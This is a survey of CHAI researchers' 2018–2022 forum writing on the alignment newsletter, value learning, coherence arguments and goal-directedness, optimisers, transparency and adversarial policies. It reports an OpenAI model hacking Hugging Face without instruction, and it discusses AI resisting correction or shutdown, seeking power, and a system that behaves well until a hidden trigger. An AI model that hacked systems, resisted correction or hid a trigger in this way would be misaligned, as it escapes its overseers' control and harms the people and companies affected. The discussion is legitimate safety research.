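# CHAI researchers' writing on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, 2018 to 2022

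## CHAI, the Alignment Forum and the Alignment Newsletter

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It studies AI alignment, which is the problem of building AI systems, including very capable ones, that do what people want. Between 2018 and 2022, four of its researchers, Rohin Shah, Daniel Filan, Adam Gleave and Andrew Critch, did much of their public thinking on two websites rather than in journals. These were LessWrong, a discussion site where anyone can comment, and the AI Alignment Forum, a members-only site attached to it.

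Shah started his doctorate on program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. He moved to CHAI at the start of his fourth year, around autumn 2017, according to the speaker's note for his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*. By late 2021 he had left for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so the last newsletters and his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky came after his time at CHAI. Filan and Gleave were doctoral students at the centre. Filan later went to METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Gleave co-founded the research non-profit FAR.AI in 2022. Critch was a research scientist at CHAI and co-founded the company Encultured AI in 2022.

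Their arguments use a few terms from machine learning. In reinforcement learning, a system (the "agent") acts in an environment, and a training algorithm adjusts it by trial and error so that it collects more reward. A reward is a number the agent receives as it acts, like points in a video game. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action, given what has happened so far. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

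The Alignment Forum replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *AI Alignment Forum*, a beta version was announced on 10 July 2018 and the site launched on 29 October. It had between 50 and 100 members, from CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and similar places. Only members could post, but everything they posted also appeared on LessWrong, and a member could promote an outsider's LessWrong comment to the forum. The developers wanted specialists to be able to talk without explaining the basics each time, and newcomers to have a way of getting noticed.

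For its first few weeks, the forum published a daily post from one of three sequences, or series of posts meant to be read in order. The first covered embedded agency, the problems of an agent that is itself part of the world it reasons about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, introduced it on its blog on launch day (MIRI, 2018). Another sequence covered iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for building a capable system in steps, with people using weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones. Shah compiled the third, on value learning. Three years later, the site's *Welcome & FAQ!* listed several hundred contributors, about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments.

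### The newsletter from 2018 to 2022

By then Shah was already better known for the Alignment Newsletter. His *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019) traces it to a CHAI seminar, where someone suggested that the researchers take turns finding new papers for each other. Shah already had a system for doing this and volunteered to do it for everyone. He sent the emails internally for a little under two months, then made them public. The first public issue, dated 9 April 2018, went to Shah and one test recipient. The second went to 141 subscribers, and a year later there were 889.

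Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks began contributing summaries in autumn 2018. Their help was not enough, and in summer 2019 the newsletter dropped to one issue every two weeks. Shah called for contributors in August. The next month, CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) announced eight active summarisers, optional pay for everyone who helped, and a separate publisher, Georg Arndt. The newsletter returned to weekly issues. Robert Miles read the newsletter aloud for a podcast.

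Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021) reports 2,443 subscribers. The share who opened a typical issue had dropped from just over 50% to around 39%, though the number of opens had risen from about 450 to about 950. Over half of the nine contributors no longer wrote summaries, and Shah was again writing most of the content. He still considered the contributor scheme a success. He had chosen not to recruit more people because he now wanted to write a different kind of newsletter.

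The *Alignment Newsletter* had more than 2,600 readers by March 2022, according to its EA Forum entry. No issues came out between issue 171 in January and issue 172 in July, which had an apology for the hiatus in its title. Issue 173, on DeepMind's language models, also came out in July and is the last one listed on Shah's index page, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018).

### How an item worked

Shah's *Alignment Newsletter #31* (2018) came out on 5 November, a week after the forum's launch. It opens with two highlights, the launch and an OpenAI result in which an agent beat average human performance at the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* because it earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The other entries are grouped under headings such as "Verification" and "Learning human intent". Many entries list only a title and the authors' names. Full entries also have a summary, followed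 by the summariser's opinion under its own label.

One full entry covers a post on decision theory by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI. The summary explains why an embedded agent has trouble asking "what if I had done something else?" Suppose the agent must choose between $5 and $10, and by reasoning about itself it works out that it will take the $5. Then "I take the $10" is false, and in ordinary logic a false premise implies anything. The agent can therefore prove that taking the $10 would get it $0, so it takes the $5. In his opinion on the post, Shah warned that he had not thought much about the topic. He guessed that people handle such questions with rough causal models of parts of the world, and he doubted that there is one "correct" way to answer them.

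All of this was in a public spreadsheet, from which a script generated the weekly email. The script rejected any entry that had an opinion but no summary. Shah wanted readers to think of the spreadsheet as the main product and the email as a list of changes to it. A researcher who came across a new paper could search the spreadsheet for it and read the summary before deciding whether to read the whole paper. Shah did this himself a couple of times a week. The spreadsheet had nothing from before 2018 and little on agent foundations, which he found hard to understand.

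In April 2019 a reader told Shah that they would comment more if they could correct a summary before it reached the email subscribers. Shah came to allow this by posting a "planned summary" as a comment under the original post. For example, issue 94 covered John Wentworth's argument that the central problem of alignment is translating between a person's concepts and an AI system's. Shah's draft said that the system's concepts might be detailed low-level simulations. Wentworth replied that the draft captured the key ideas, but pointed Shah to an answer he had given elsewhere on why the problem remains even if the system thinks in higher-level terms. Shah had meant the simulations only as an example, so he rewrote the line to say that the concepts "could be very alien to us", with simulations as one case, and published that version. He did not change his opinion, which was that he liked the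 view but would not call translation *the* central problem, since it also matters what the system is optimising for.

### What Shah thought it achieved

Each issue took Shah about 15 hours, for a total of 700 to 800 hours over the first year. He estimated that he would not have spent 300 to 400 of those hours without the newsletter. He was less sure of the benefits. His main aim was to keep technical researchers informed about parts of the field other than their own. He also hoped to help newcomers who had no mentor, and to improve the reputation of alignment research, CHAI and himself. He wrote that reputation alone would not have justified the time. His best guess was that the newsletter was worth it, but he saw a "non-negligible chance" that he was wrong.

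He knew little about his readers. Apart from one colleague at CHAI, someone commented on the content perhaps once every three or four weeks. He estimated that even if most of the field had subscribed, they would make up only 100 to 200 of the 889 subscribers. He looked up 25 subscribers chosen at random. Six were researchers with no visible interest in existential risk, and he could not easily find another five. He could rarely tell why someone he did not already know had signed up.

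Readers who replied to the retrospective were more positive. One did not know how they would find new papers and posts without the newsletter. A college student was learning by looking up whatever they did not understand. Several described themselves as laypeople who followed the field casually. But these were a few readers who chose to reply, and their replies are better evidence about newcomers than about the working researchers Shah was writing for.

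He also worried that the newsletter could do harm. If nearly everyone in a small field reads it, they may all pick up a belief from it and then take each other's agreement as further evidence. This was one reason he kept strong criticism out of the public version and put it in a private edition for CHAI. Another was that he expected his opinion of a paper he disliked to improve about 90% of the time once he had talked to its authors. He accepted that, as a result, readers did not get everything he believed.

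In 2019 Shah thought the risk of such a cascade was low, partly because the newsletter contained so much that no single idea was likely to spread from it. A commenter agreed, because the opinions were clearly labelled as Shah's own. Shah replied that the case to worry about was one where he was wrong.

Two years later he was covering fewer items at greater length. His views had settled soon after the first retrospective, and he now chose articles partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment. He said so openly, warned readers not to treat inclusion as a verdict on anyone's work, and said that other researchers would choose quite different articles. This weakens the 2019 argument, because a newsletter with fewer items, chosen to fit one person's framework, is more likely to cause a shared mistake. In 2019 he had said that the "big" idea his newsletter repeated most was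 his opposition to the picture of AI risk associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and with Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. He noted then that this picture was still common among researchers.

### The late 2021 MIRI conversations

In late 2021 MIRI published a series of long text chats about how hard alignment is. Ngo had debated Yudkowsky in one of them, and on 6 November Shah emailed them both a draft newsletter summary to check. Yudkowsky objected to several phrases, including "His main argument". He said he had been answering Ngo's particular questions, and asked people not to call anything his main argument unless he had done so himself. *Alignment Newsletter #171* (Alignment Newsletter Podcast, 2022) instead has "His argument in this dialogue". The draft also gave Shah's own opinion, which started a new debate that lasted several days.

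In Shah's summary, Yudkowsky expects AI developers to keep going until somebody's system destroys the world, unless someone first uses AI for a "pivotal act" that prevents this. On this view, plans that powerful come from reasoning about consequences and finding ways around obstacles. Training selects for systems that can do this but does not determine their goals, and most goals are easier to achieve by surviving and gaining power. Shah agreed that high-impact plans need such reasoning and that this reasoning makes them dangerous. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky, partly because he thought partial safeguards might hold up to the level of ability that a pivotal act requires. He also thought the reasoning might end up aimed at something good enough without much effort, and he expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest projects.

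Yudkowsky complained that optimists never said concretely what an AI that "helps with alignment" would do, so it could sound powerful in one sentence and safe in the next. Shah offered examples. An AI assistant could label the parts of a neural network in terms people understand, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs on which another system behaves badly. Yudkowsky thought that better transparency would mostly give us stronger evidence that our systems planned to kill us, without giving us a way to stop them. Shah pointed out that developers could also change the system by training it on the bad inputs.

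Shah and Yudkowsky differed most sharply over what carries over from training. Shah proposed training a system on human ratings of its replies to emails and tweets, where mistakes are survivable, and asked what would happen when the same system faced far more dangerous tasks. Yudkowsky expected its planning skill to carry over and its "corrigibility" to fail, meaning whatever would keep it from fighting its makers if they had built it wrong. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, supported this by arguing that every training problem rewards the general habits of effective thought, while human values are not built into the problems in that way. Shah replied that text on the internet is full of human values and that training on human feedback is not far removed from them. He saw no strong reason to be sure the scheme would fail, though he did not claim it was safe.

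Part of the argument turned out to be a misunderstanding. Shah first offered cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) as a kind of corrigible agent. In CIRL, a framework from CHAI, an AI system is unsure what people want and learns it from their behaviour. Yudkowsky answered that such an agent stops accepting correction once it thinks it knows enough, and that nobody knows how to set its starting assumptions so that it ends up with the right values. Shah agreed that it would not let people shut it down and that he had been using "corrigibility" to mean something else. He kept a narrower claim, that maximising expected utility does not rule out learning what is good, and the others accepted it.

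Yudkowsky's confidence confused Shah most. Shah could agree that a *guarantee* of safety would require solving each problem Yudkowsky raised, but he did not see why leaving some unsolved would mean near-certain death. Yudkowsky compared the situation to rocketry, where the forces are so large that surprises are nearly always bad, and said that his colleagues were planning for a world without such surprises. Shah suggested that the crux might be whether work on weaker, controllable systems tells us anything about a superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied that it tells us something, and gave the Dartmouth project of the 1950s as an example. He said that when the project failed to produce strong AI over a summer, the researchers learned that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but not how to solve it.

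## The value learning sequence and the dispute over goal-directed AI

*Value Learning*, the sequence Shah compiled for the forum's launch, has 18 posts in three parts. The first part is about ambitious value learning, which means using human behaviour to infer a utility function good enough for a powerful AI to maximise without limit. The second is about why anyone should expect an AI system to have a utility function. The third covers narrow value learning, where a system learns what people want in a particular task or setting. The concluding post came out on 3 February 2019.

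Shah wrote 13 of the posts and reprinted the other five. Four of the reprints make up most of part one: one each by Paul Christiano, Stuart Armstrong and Jacob Steinhardt, and one by Owain Evans and Steinhardt. The fifth, also by Christiano, compares ambitious and narrow value learning. Shah wrote all four posts in part two, one of which started an argument that people were still having in 2026.

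### Why behaviour does not reveal values

Shah's opening post, *What is ambitious value learning?*, considers the easiest version of the problem. The designer is assumed to have unlimited computing power and data, and can even put a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of their life so far, and watch what they do. The AI learns a utility function from this data and then maximises it. Imitation is not enough because the aim is to do better than people do for themselves, and a system that copies a person also copies their mistakes.

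To do better than a person, the system has to separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. In his reprinted post, Christiano argues that this stays hard even if we know what the person would do in every possible situation. In his own post, Armstrong shows why by modeling a person as a reward function R, which describes what they want, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. The person's policy is then p(R). We can observe the policy, but not p or R separately, and very different pairs produce the same policy. The person might be perfectly rational and have reward R, or perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst action by their own standards, and have reward −R. They might also have no preferences and a planner that simply outputs those actions.

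Someone who always orders tea may like tea and choose well, hate tea and choose as badly as possible, or have no preference and order it out of habit. More observations cannot show which is true, because all three explanations imply the same action in every situation. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help either, because "perfectly rational" and "no preferences" are both very short descriptions of a planner, while a realistic description of human error is long. So the system needs an assumption from outside the data about when people's choices reflect what they want.

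The two posts on model mis-specification are about how a wrong assumption leads a system to infer the wrong values. Suppose someone means to save money but spends it every payday. A system that assumes people plan consistently will conclude that this person values spending more than saving, and will help them spend.

In the comments, Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, raised a further problem. Someone given different life experiences would become a different person with different values, so the simulations might not reveal any single utility function. Shah answered that if this is right, it rules out every scheme in which an AI maximises a utility function, not only this one. Wei Dai then suggested first asking people how they want their lives to go while they work out their values, and learning the full utility function only from lives of that kind. Shah thought this might work,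 but pointed out that it also assumes something about mistakes, that people can be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. They might, for example, insist on freedom from manipulation when they would have been better off listening to the AI's arguments.

Shah had also tried to learn the mistakes from data. On Filan's podcast, AXRP (2020), he agreed with Filan's summary of the idea, which was that a system must find out how people are trying to do something in order to find out what they are trying to do. One bias he gave as an example was hyperbolic discounting, where people discount the future more than could plausibly be rational. In a 2019 paper, Shah and three colleagues trained a neural network to stand in for the planner and tested it on simulated agents with known biases in small grid worlds. One version first trained the network on some tasks where the reward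 was known, while the other started from the assumption that the agent was close to rational.

Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was an approximate planner, and using it in place of an exact one reduced accuracy by more than learning the bias improved it. Shah and his colleagues concluded that systems would need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future. Both versions also relied on the kind of outside assumption that Armstrong argued was necessary, so the paper does not refute him.

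### Narrow value learning

Part three covers alternatives to a complete account of human values. One option is to keep the AI unsure about the reward, as in CIRL, because it has a reason to ask questions while it is unsure. Shah also discusses the human side of the interaction, since people can correct a system only if they have some idea of what it is doing.

Another post proposes that AI systems learn human norms. People with very different values already live together by following norms, most of which are prohibitions. A system could learn these without working out what would make the world as good as possible. But norms develop in familiar situations, and a powerful AI could create unfamiliar ones.

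Part one questioned the assumption that a reward or utility function can describe human preferences well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, and the usual methods of training on human feedback all still rely on this assumption.

### Does every agent maximise a utility function?

Part two is about coherence arguments. According to these, an agent that cannot be modelled as maximising expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is certain to do worse than another. Yudkowsky's example is an agent that pays to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco, because it always prefers the next city to the one it is in. At $50 a trip, it ends up back where it started, $150 poorer. A superintelligent agent would presumably notice and fix any such failure that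 we could spot. On this argument, it will therefore look to us like an expected utility maximiser, and many people think such maximisers are dangerous.

The trouble is the last step, argues Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. Take any policy at all. Let h be the history so far and a an action, and define a utility function as follows:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

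The policy scores 1 at every step, which is the highest possible score, so it maximises U whatever it does. The claim that an agent maximises expected utility therefore rules out no behaviour, and is not enough by itself to show that the agent is dangerous.

Shah's best-known example is a robot that constantly twitches. In the comments he settled on a version in which a random number generator drives the robot's motors. This robot maximises a utility function of the kind above, but it isn't pursuing a goal, and nobody can exploit it. One commenter objected that the robot might seize resources to keep twitching. Shah replied that such a robot would be *trying* to maximise its twitching, whereas the random number generator isn't trying to do anything. If the robot breaks down, the utility function we attribute to it must have assigned a 1 to breaking down at that moment.

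A researcher who had used the same construction in an earlier paper pointed out a technical problem. Suppose the policy ends the episode after two steps, for a total utility of 2. Another agent deviates on the first step and scores 0 for it, but this keeps the episode going. It then follows the policy for nine more steps and ends up with 9, so the original policy is no longer optimal. The fix is to give 0 on every step from the first deviation onward. The second agent then gets 0 in total, an agent that deviates on the second step gets 1, and the policy's 2 is the maximum. Shah said he had been assuming that episodes never end, in which case either version works.

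John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles obey a few axioms, the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, according to some utility function. The theorem does not restrict what the agent can have preferences about, so the construction is consistent with it. Shah later made a related argument by considering a world without chance, where the AI can predict everything. If AI is dangerous, he argued, it should be just as dangerous in that world. But almost all that is left of the theorem there is transitivity (an agent that chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C), which is too little to derive an AI takeover from.

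Shah did not claim that AI systems will lack goals. He "wholeheartedly" agreed that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot, but this is a fact about people and does not follow from the theorem. The next post in the sequence discusses such facts, including that people want things done and that goal-directed systems are an efficient way to do them. Shah also expected an AI built with an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time. He concluded that the case for danger depends on empirical claims, which could turn out to be false, and that researchers should therefore consider designs without goals.

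The weak spot in Shah's argument is that he left the meaning of "goal-directed" to intuition. Without a definition, nobody can prove that the twitching robot is not goal-directed, though few people in the debate have wanted to call it that.

### The replies from 2019 to 2021

Richard Ngo replied in February 2019 and tried to find a version of coherence that does rule out some behaviour. Whether behaviour is coherent depends on what counts as an outcome. The traveller who pays to go in a circle is incoherent if an outcome is the state of the world at one moment, but not necessarily if it is a whole history, since the traveller may prefer a history that includes the circular trip.

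As Shah had said, any behaviour can count as coherent if preferences are over whole histories. But Ngo found that defining preferences over momentary states excludes reasonable goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and no single moment contains enough information to show whether they succeeded. An agent that is indifferent between all states can also do anything and still count as coherent. And the traveller never returns to quite the same state, having aged a little and gained some memories. Ngo concluded that Shah was broadly right and that it would be better to talk openly about goal-directedness, though the concept is vague, than to rely on formal coherence.

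Wei Dai thought Yudkowsky's argument could be saved by defining outcomes more coarsely. He reasoned that every powerful agent is produced by some kind of optimisation, which will tend to remove whatever counts as a loss by its own standards. Two histories could therefore count as the same outcome if the difference between them wouldn't matter to any optimisation process. The exact sequence of a robot's twitches wouldn't matter, so no utility function over these outcomes singles that sequence out, and Shah's construction fails. This is a good answer to the construction, but it relies on a fact about how agents come about, and Shah's complaint was that the argument needed such facts. Wei Dai also thought that Shah had misread Yudkowsky, who allowed that a powerful agent might not be highly optimised. Shah became less sure of his reading after that, though he would still have bet on it at even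 odds.

In late 2019, during LessWrong's review of the best posts of 2018, Ronny Fernandez called Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed a connection between maximising utility and being goal-directed. He suggested that a system looks goal-directed roughly when its behaviour is easiest to predict by treating it as a maximiser. A rock does not, because its behaviour is easy to predict without a utility function. Shah replied, mostly by quoting his own writing, that he had considered and argued against this definition in the previous post of the sequence.

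Filan reviewed the post favourably, although he was himself worried about goal-directedness. He thought it valuable because it limits which arguments for that worry are valid. He was less happy with the title, because he counted among coherence arguments the claim that a sensible agent won't give away limitless dollars for nothing, which does imply some goal-directedness. Shah answered that no theorem forbids such giving, and that you might give someone all your money because you trust them to spend it better or because you care about their happiness. Filan explained that he had meant theorems that take "no limitless giving" as an axiom. The goal-directedness in such theorems would come from that axiom.

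Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, was more critical. She accepted the core argument but doubted it was aimed at anything Yudkowsky had said. She read him as claiming that *if* an agent is goal-directed, expected utility is the right way to model it. She also thought the world would need powerful goal-directed agents to defend itself against unaligned ones. Shah replied that whatever Yudkowsky meant, readers were inferring the stronger claim.

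They also disagreed about whether planning requires goals. Shah gave the example of Google Maps, which finds good plans but leaves people to carry them out and does not seek power. Kosoy answered that Google Maps works inside a model of the world that people gave it. A general system must build its own, she argued, and any good enough model will show that resources and survival are useful. She added that having a person carry out the plan would not help much, because a person who follows a plan they can't understand is just an extension of the AI.

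In the same exchange, Shah said he had also changed his mind about deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward. When he wrote the sequence, he had not expected it to lead to general AI. He now thought this more likely, and so thought powerful systems were more likely to be goal-directed. This did not change the logical argument, but it made the missing empirical premise more plausible.

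Others were trying to state that premise exactly. Issawiki's *Coherence and goal-directed agency discussion* calls the debate one of the "big discussions" in AI safety between 2018 and 2020, and asks what X must be for an "expected utility maximiser + X" to be dangerous. One candidate is that the agent can turn extra resources into extra utility, an assumption in a paper by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. Another is that its reward function is typical. Alex Turner proved that most randomly drawn reward functions favour policies that keep many options open. The twitching robot is an exception because its reward function is unusual. Turner acknowledged that training does not draw reward functions at random, but he did not think this mattered much.

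Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that if we know only that a future system is an agent of some kind, coherence arguments should raise our estimate of the probability that it will end up strongly goal-directed. The system may care about nothing, in which case coherence arguments give it no reason to change. But it may instead care about outcomes in an inconsistent way and so waste things it values, which gives it or its makers a reason to remove the inconsistency. The estimate should rise because the system could be of either kind. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, published two weeks later by Grace's research group, also accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour but still finds some pressure towards goals.

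Shah replied by distinguishing agents with no goals, weak goals and strong goals. He accepted that coherence arguments can explain why an agent would move from weak goals to strong ones, but not why an agent with no goals would acquire them. He had been disputing that second step. Grace agreed that separating the two steps would help. She also suggested changing "imply" in his title to "entail", because in ordinary speech "imply" often means "make more likely". The post is now called *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*.

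Ngo thought Grace had not dealt with the main problem. In his view, every agent maximises some utility function, so a better argument that AI systems will become coherent maximisers is of little use until someone explains what being one would mean for a real system.

### Do the coherence theorems exist?

Shah had accepted that an agent which breaks the axioms will sometimes choose a strategy when another is certain to do better. *There are no coherence theorems* denies that any theorem proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences which obey the axioms have a utility function, but their result does not show what happens to an agent that breaks the axioms.

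The post focuses on completeness, the axiom that an agent must either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Someone choosing between two careers may have no preference without being indifferent, since a small pay rise in one would not settle the choice. The standard worry is that an agent with incomplete preferences could swap A for B, and then B for a slightly worse version of A. It can avoid this loss, while keeping its preferences incomplete, by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

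One commenter called the title "just straightforwardly wrong", because the theorems are real and do concern a kind of coherence. The commenter also found completeness reasonable and the argument against it weak. The first complaint is mostly about wording. The second matters more, because if the rule for avoiding losses works, even an agent that cares about outcomes need not become an expected utility maximiser.

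### The dispute in 2026

In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test broke into the AI company Hugging Face on its own. Hugging Face's chief executive describes the incident in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI model "very weird and unprecedented"* (2026). Yudkowsky mentioned it soon afterwards in a comment on Shah's post and said the objection had missed the original argument. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap. A trader can take three cents from it and leave it with the fruit it started with. In theory the agent might value histories full of circular trades. But reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes penalizes circular strategies, so it would eliminate such a preference. He argued that evolution did the same to animals.

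A commenter replied that the argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason still to be given. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek power. Shah's point was that the second part is not enough without the first. Companies do train their models by grading outcomes, which is a good reason to believe the first part. The commenter expected future AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but wanted people to argue for this openly, because it is not a theorem and an alignment method might avoid it.

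This seems right, and it is close to the conclusion that Wei Dai's suggestion had led to in 2019. Yudkowsky's reply gives a strong reason to expect systems trained on outcomes to have goals. But it does not show that coherence alone produces goals, which is the only claim Shah had denied.

Another participant objected that this use of "coherence arguments" was too narrow, since people have long used the phrase for a wide class of arguments that includes Yudkowsky's. The commenter answered with the example of a classroom of teenagers playing a pretend stock market. The teenagers care only about making the prices show funny numbers, not about ending up with money, so they pass up easy profits. The objector replied that those players would soon run out of money, and anyone who traded coherently would take over the market. The commenter answered that this again assumes somebody who cares about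 the final result.

*Foom and doom 2* argues for the missing premise at greater length. It predicts that superintelligent systems will care about outcomes and little else, at least until someone invents a technique to prevent it. A reader objected that this attributes too strong a view to Yudkowsky, who may never have said that *all* of a system's preferences would be about future outcomes.

One sceptic, writing while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in use, argued that agents built from language models have problems, but mostly not the ones the coherence picture predicts. The sceptic doubted that anyone had seriously expected Sonnet 4.5 to hack into Anthropic to avoid being replaced. Another observed that the things people do to become more capable often don't make them more coherent, and sometimes make them less so. The Hugging Face break-in weakens the first argument, since a model did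 hack a real company without being told to. But it was a single episode during a test. To show coherent goals of the kind Yudkowsky describes, a model would have to steer towards the same outcomes across many different situations.

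## Daniel Filan's posts and podcast, and Adam Gleave's adversarial policies

The dispute over coherence was mostly about what we can infer about a system's goals from its behaviour. Filan wanted to look inside the system instead. He worried that programmers might unknowingly end up with an optimiser in their code. For example, if they used reinforcement learning to find a neural network that earns a lot of reward, the network might itself choose actions by how well they score on some measure of its own. That measure could match the reward throughout training but differ from it in the outside world. Filan wanted a definition of optimisation that a developer could check from the code before running it.

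### What counts as an optimiser

On one common kind of definition, a system optimises for something if there is much more of it than there would be if the system did not exist or did something random. Filan gives two counterexamples in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018). The first, which came largely from Abram Demski, is the lid of a water bottle. Far more water stays in the bottle with the lid on, but the lid is only a rigid object that somebody designed for that purpose. Filan admits that this example isn't decisive, because Yudkowsky's version of the definition excludes anything that is simpler to describe as an object than as an optimiser, including the lid.

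The second counterexample is Filan's liver, which is too complicated for that reply to work. His bank balance is much higher than it would be without his liver, because he would be dead and earning nothing. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything his liver could do to raise the balance further. But it would be odd to say his liver is optimising his bank balance.

One commenter pointed out that people design lids and evolution shaped livers, so optimisers had produced both, and suggested calling such things "downstream" of an optimiser. Filan agreed that this was important, but thought the wording would make the Earth's crust downstream of something that optimises the number of Holiday Inns. Another commenter argued that optimisers exist only in the observer's mind. The commenter compared them to bubbles in boiling water, which grow, split and die much as bacteria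 do, but stop seeming alive once we know the physics. Filan replied that even if he understood a search algorithm down to the last physical detail, it would still seem to him to be optimising.

A third suggestion was to imagine a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing arms. It would stay on the bottle whatever anyone did to remove it, while an ordinary cap stays on only in a narrow range of circumstances. This distinction is close to what people in the coherence debate meant by "goal-directed", and it handles the bottle cap example quite well. But it is still a test of behaviour, so somebody would have to find out what the system does across many circumstances, and Filan wanted to avoid running a dangerous system to learn that it was dangerous.

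He later found that the definition can also exclude real optimisers. His *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* borrows from a thought experiment about moral responsibility, in which someone chooses to do something they would have ended up doing anyway. A gardener might keep a lawn short while a neighbour secretly stands ready to mow it if the gardener ever stops. The lawn would be short either way, so on this definition the gardener is not optimising for a short lawn.

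*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, used the bottle cap to distinguish things that optimise from things that an optimiser has made. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* quotes the paper's definition of an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap is not an optimiser under this definition because it does not search. One reader of Filan's post said the example helped motivate the paper's focus on what happens inside a system. In a later review, Filan still agreed with his post, but as far as he knew nobody had produced the definition he asked for, and he did not think the post had started a fruitful public conversation.

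### Reading a network before deployment

Even with a good definition, someone would have to recognise a search process among the millions of numbers that make up a neural network. On 10 June, CHAI's *Daniel Filan Posts on Mechanistic Transparency for Machine Learning* (2018) announced Filan's proposal for this. He imagined tools that would write out a trained network's algorithm as pseudocode, informal code for people to read. A developer could expand a line such as "detect cats" into simpler steps, and expand those in turn, until each piece was small enough to understand with pen and paper within an hour.

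Filan set two main conditions. Putting the pieces back together should give the original network, or one so close that the differences don't matter. The steps also have to mean something to a person. "Run the first 128 layers, then the other 128" would meet the first condition but not the second.

Wei Dai doubted that this could work, partly because of his experience as a programmer. He had once rewritten compression software from scratch because he could not find a bug in somebody else's version. His code was easier to understand, but slower. He expected that a human-level AI trained only for ability would turn into "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence", with too many interacting parts for any team to follow. He thought that training for clarity as well would be much harder and might be impossible. Filan hoped that adding a fairly simple quantity to the training objective would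 be enough to make networks readable.

Looking inside networks in this way is now a research field called mechanistic interpretability, but the post doesn't show that Filan started it. In January 2023 he added an apology for not making clear that conversations with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, and Olah's early experiments, had probably influenced the post.

In *An analytic perspective on AI alignment* (2020), Filan explained how transparency might prevent a catastrophe. Most alignment researchers he knew of had a plan for building a safe system. Filan had no such plan, and wanted a filter that would catch dangerous systems whoever built them. He thought testing in simulation would not be enough, because a simulation leaves things out. At the time, for example, nobody knew the factors of RSA-2048, a large number used as a cryptography challenge, so a system would never see them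 in training. It could behave well until it saw them and badly afterwards. Developers would therefore have to inspect the system itself. Filan assumed they would not release a system if they could easily see that it would be disastrous.

Shah wanted more people to do this research but did not believe the explanation of how it would reduce the risk. His main objection was the cost. He estimated that training a standard image classifier cost about $50, while researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years, or $2.5 million, on understanding one, which is 50,000 times as much. The adjustments he quantified, for things like collecting the data, reduce that ratio by a factor of about 40, to more than a thousand. He also expected the work to get harder with superhuman systems, which may use concepts that people don't have.

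Filan replied that the first attempt at anything is expensive and that later researchers would know what to look for. He added that the cost of training grows faster than the size of the network, so the cost of understanding could too without rising relative to the cost of training. He agreed that even a hundredfold cost would probably be too much. Another commenter pointed out that nobody understands every detail of a laptop at once, yet engineers understand laptops well enough to build and repair them. The commenter added that people had built up that understanding over years of research and could presumably do the same with neural networks. Shah accepted this for a network that developers build and study one small module at a time, though he thought working this way would make them much less competitive. He said that understanding a network that comes out of training all at once would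 be more like understanding a laptop that "fell out of the sky".

### Winning by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) looked for hidden failures from the outside, by trying to make well-trained agents fail using only another player's ordinary moves. Researchers already knew that tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier, and that similar changes to an agent's input can fool the agent. But a real attacker usually can't edit what a machine sees. A pedestrian, for example, can't change the pixels in a car's camera but can walk in front of it. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, Gleave (2020) cited Knight Capital's $460 million loss through automated trading as a reason to care about failures of automated systems.

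The experiments used two-player games between simulated robots. In one, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. In another, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper, and in a third, two robots sumo wrestle. A team at OpenAI had already trained the players for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps by self-play, meaning they practised against earlier versions of their opponents.

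Gleave's team froze a trained player, the "victim", so that it could no longer learn, then trained a new player, the "adversary", from scratch against it. Because the victim was frozen, it was effectively part of the environment, and training the adversary was an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single learner. The adversary received a positive reward at the end of a game if it won and a negative one if it lost or drew. It could play the victim as often as it liked but had no access to the victim's network. Training took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of what the victim had needed, and about eight hours on four processor cores.

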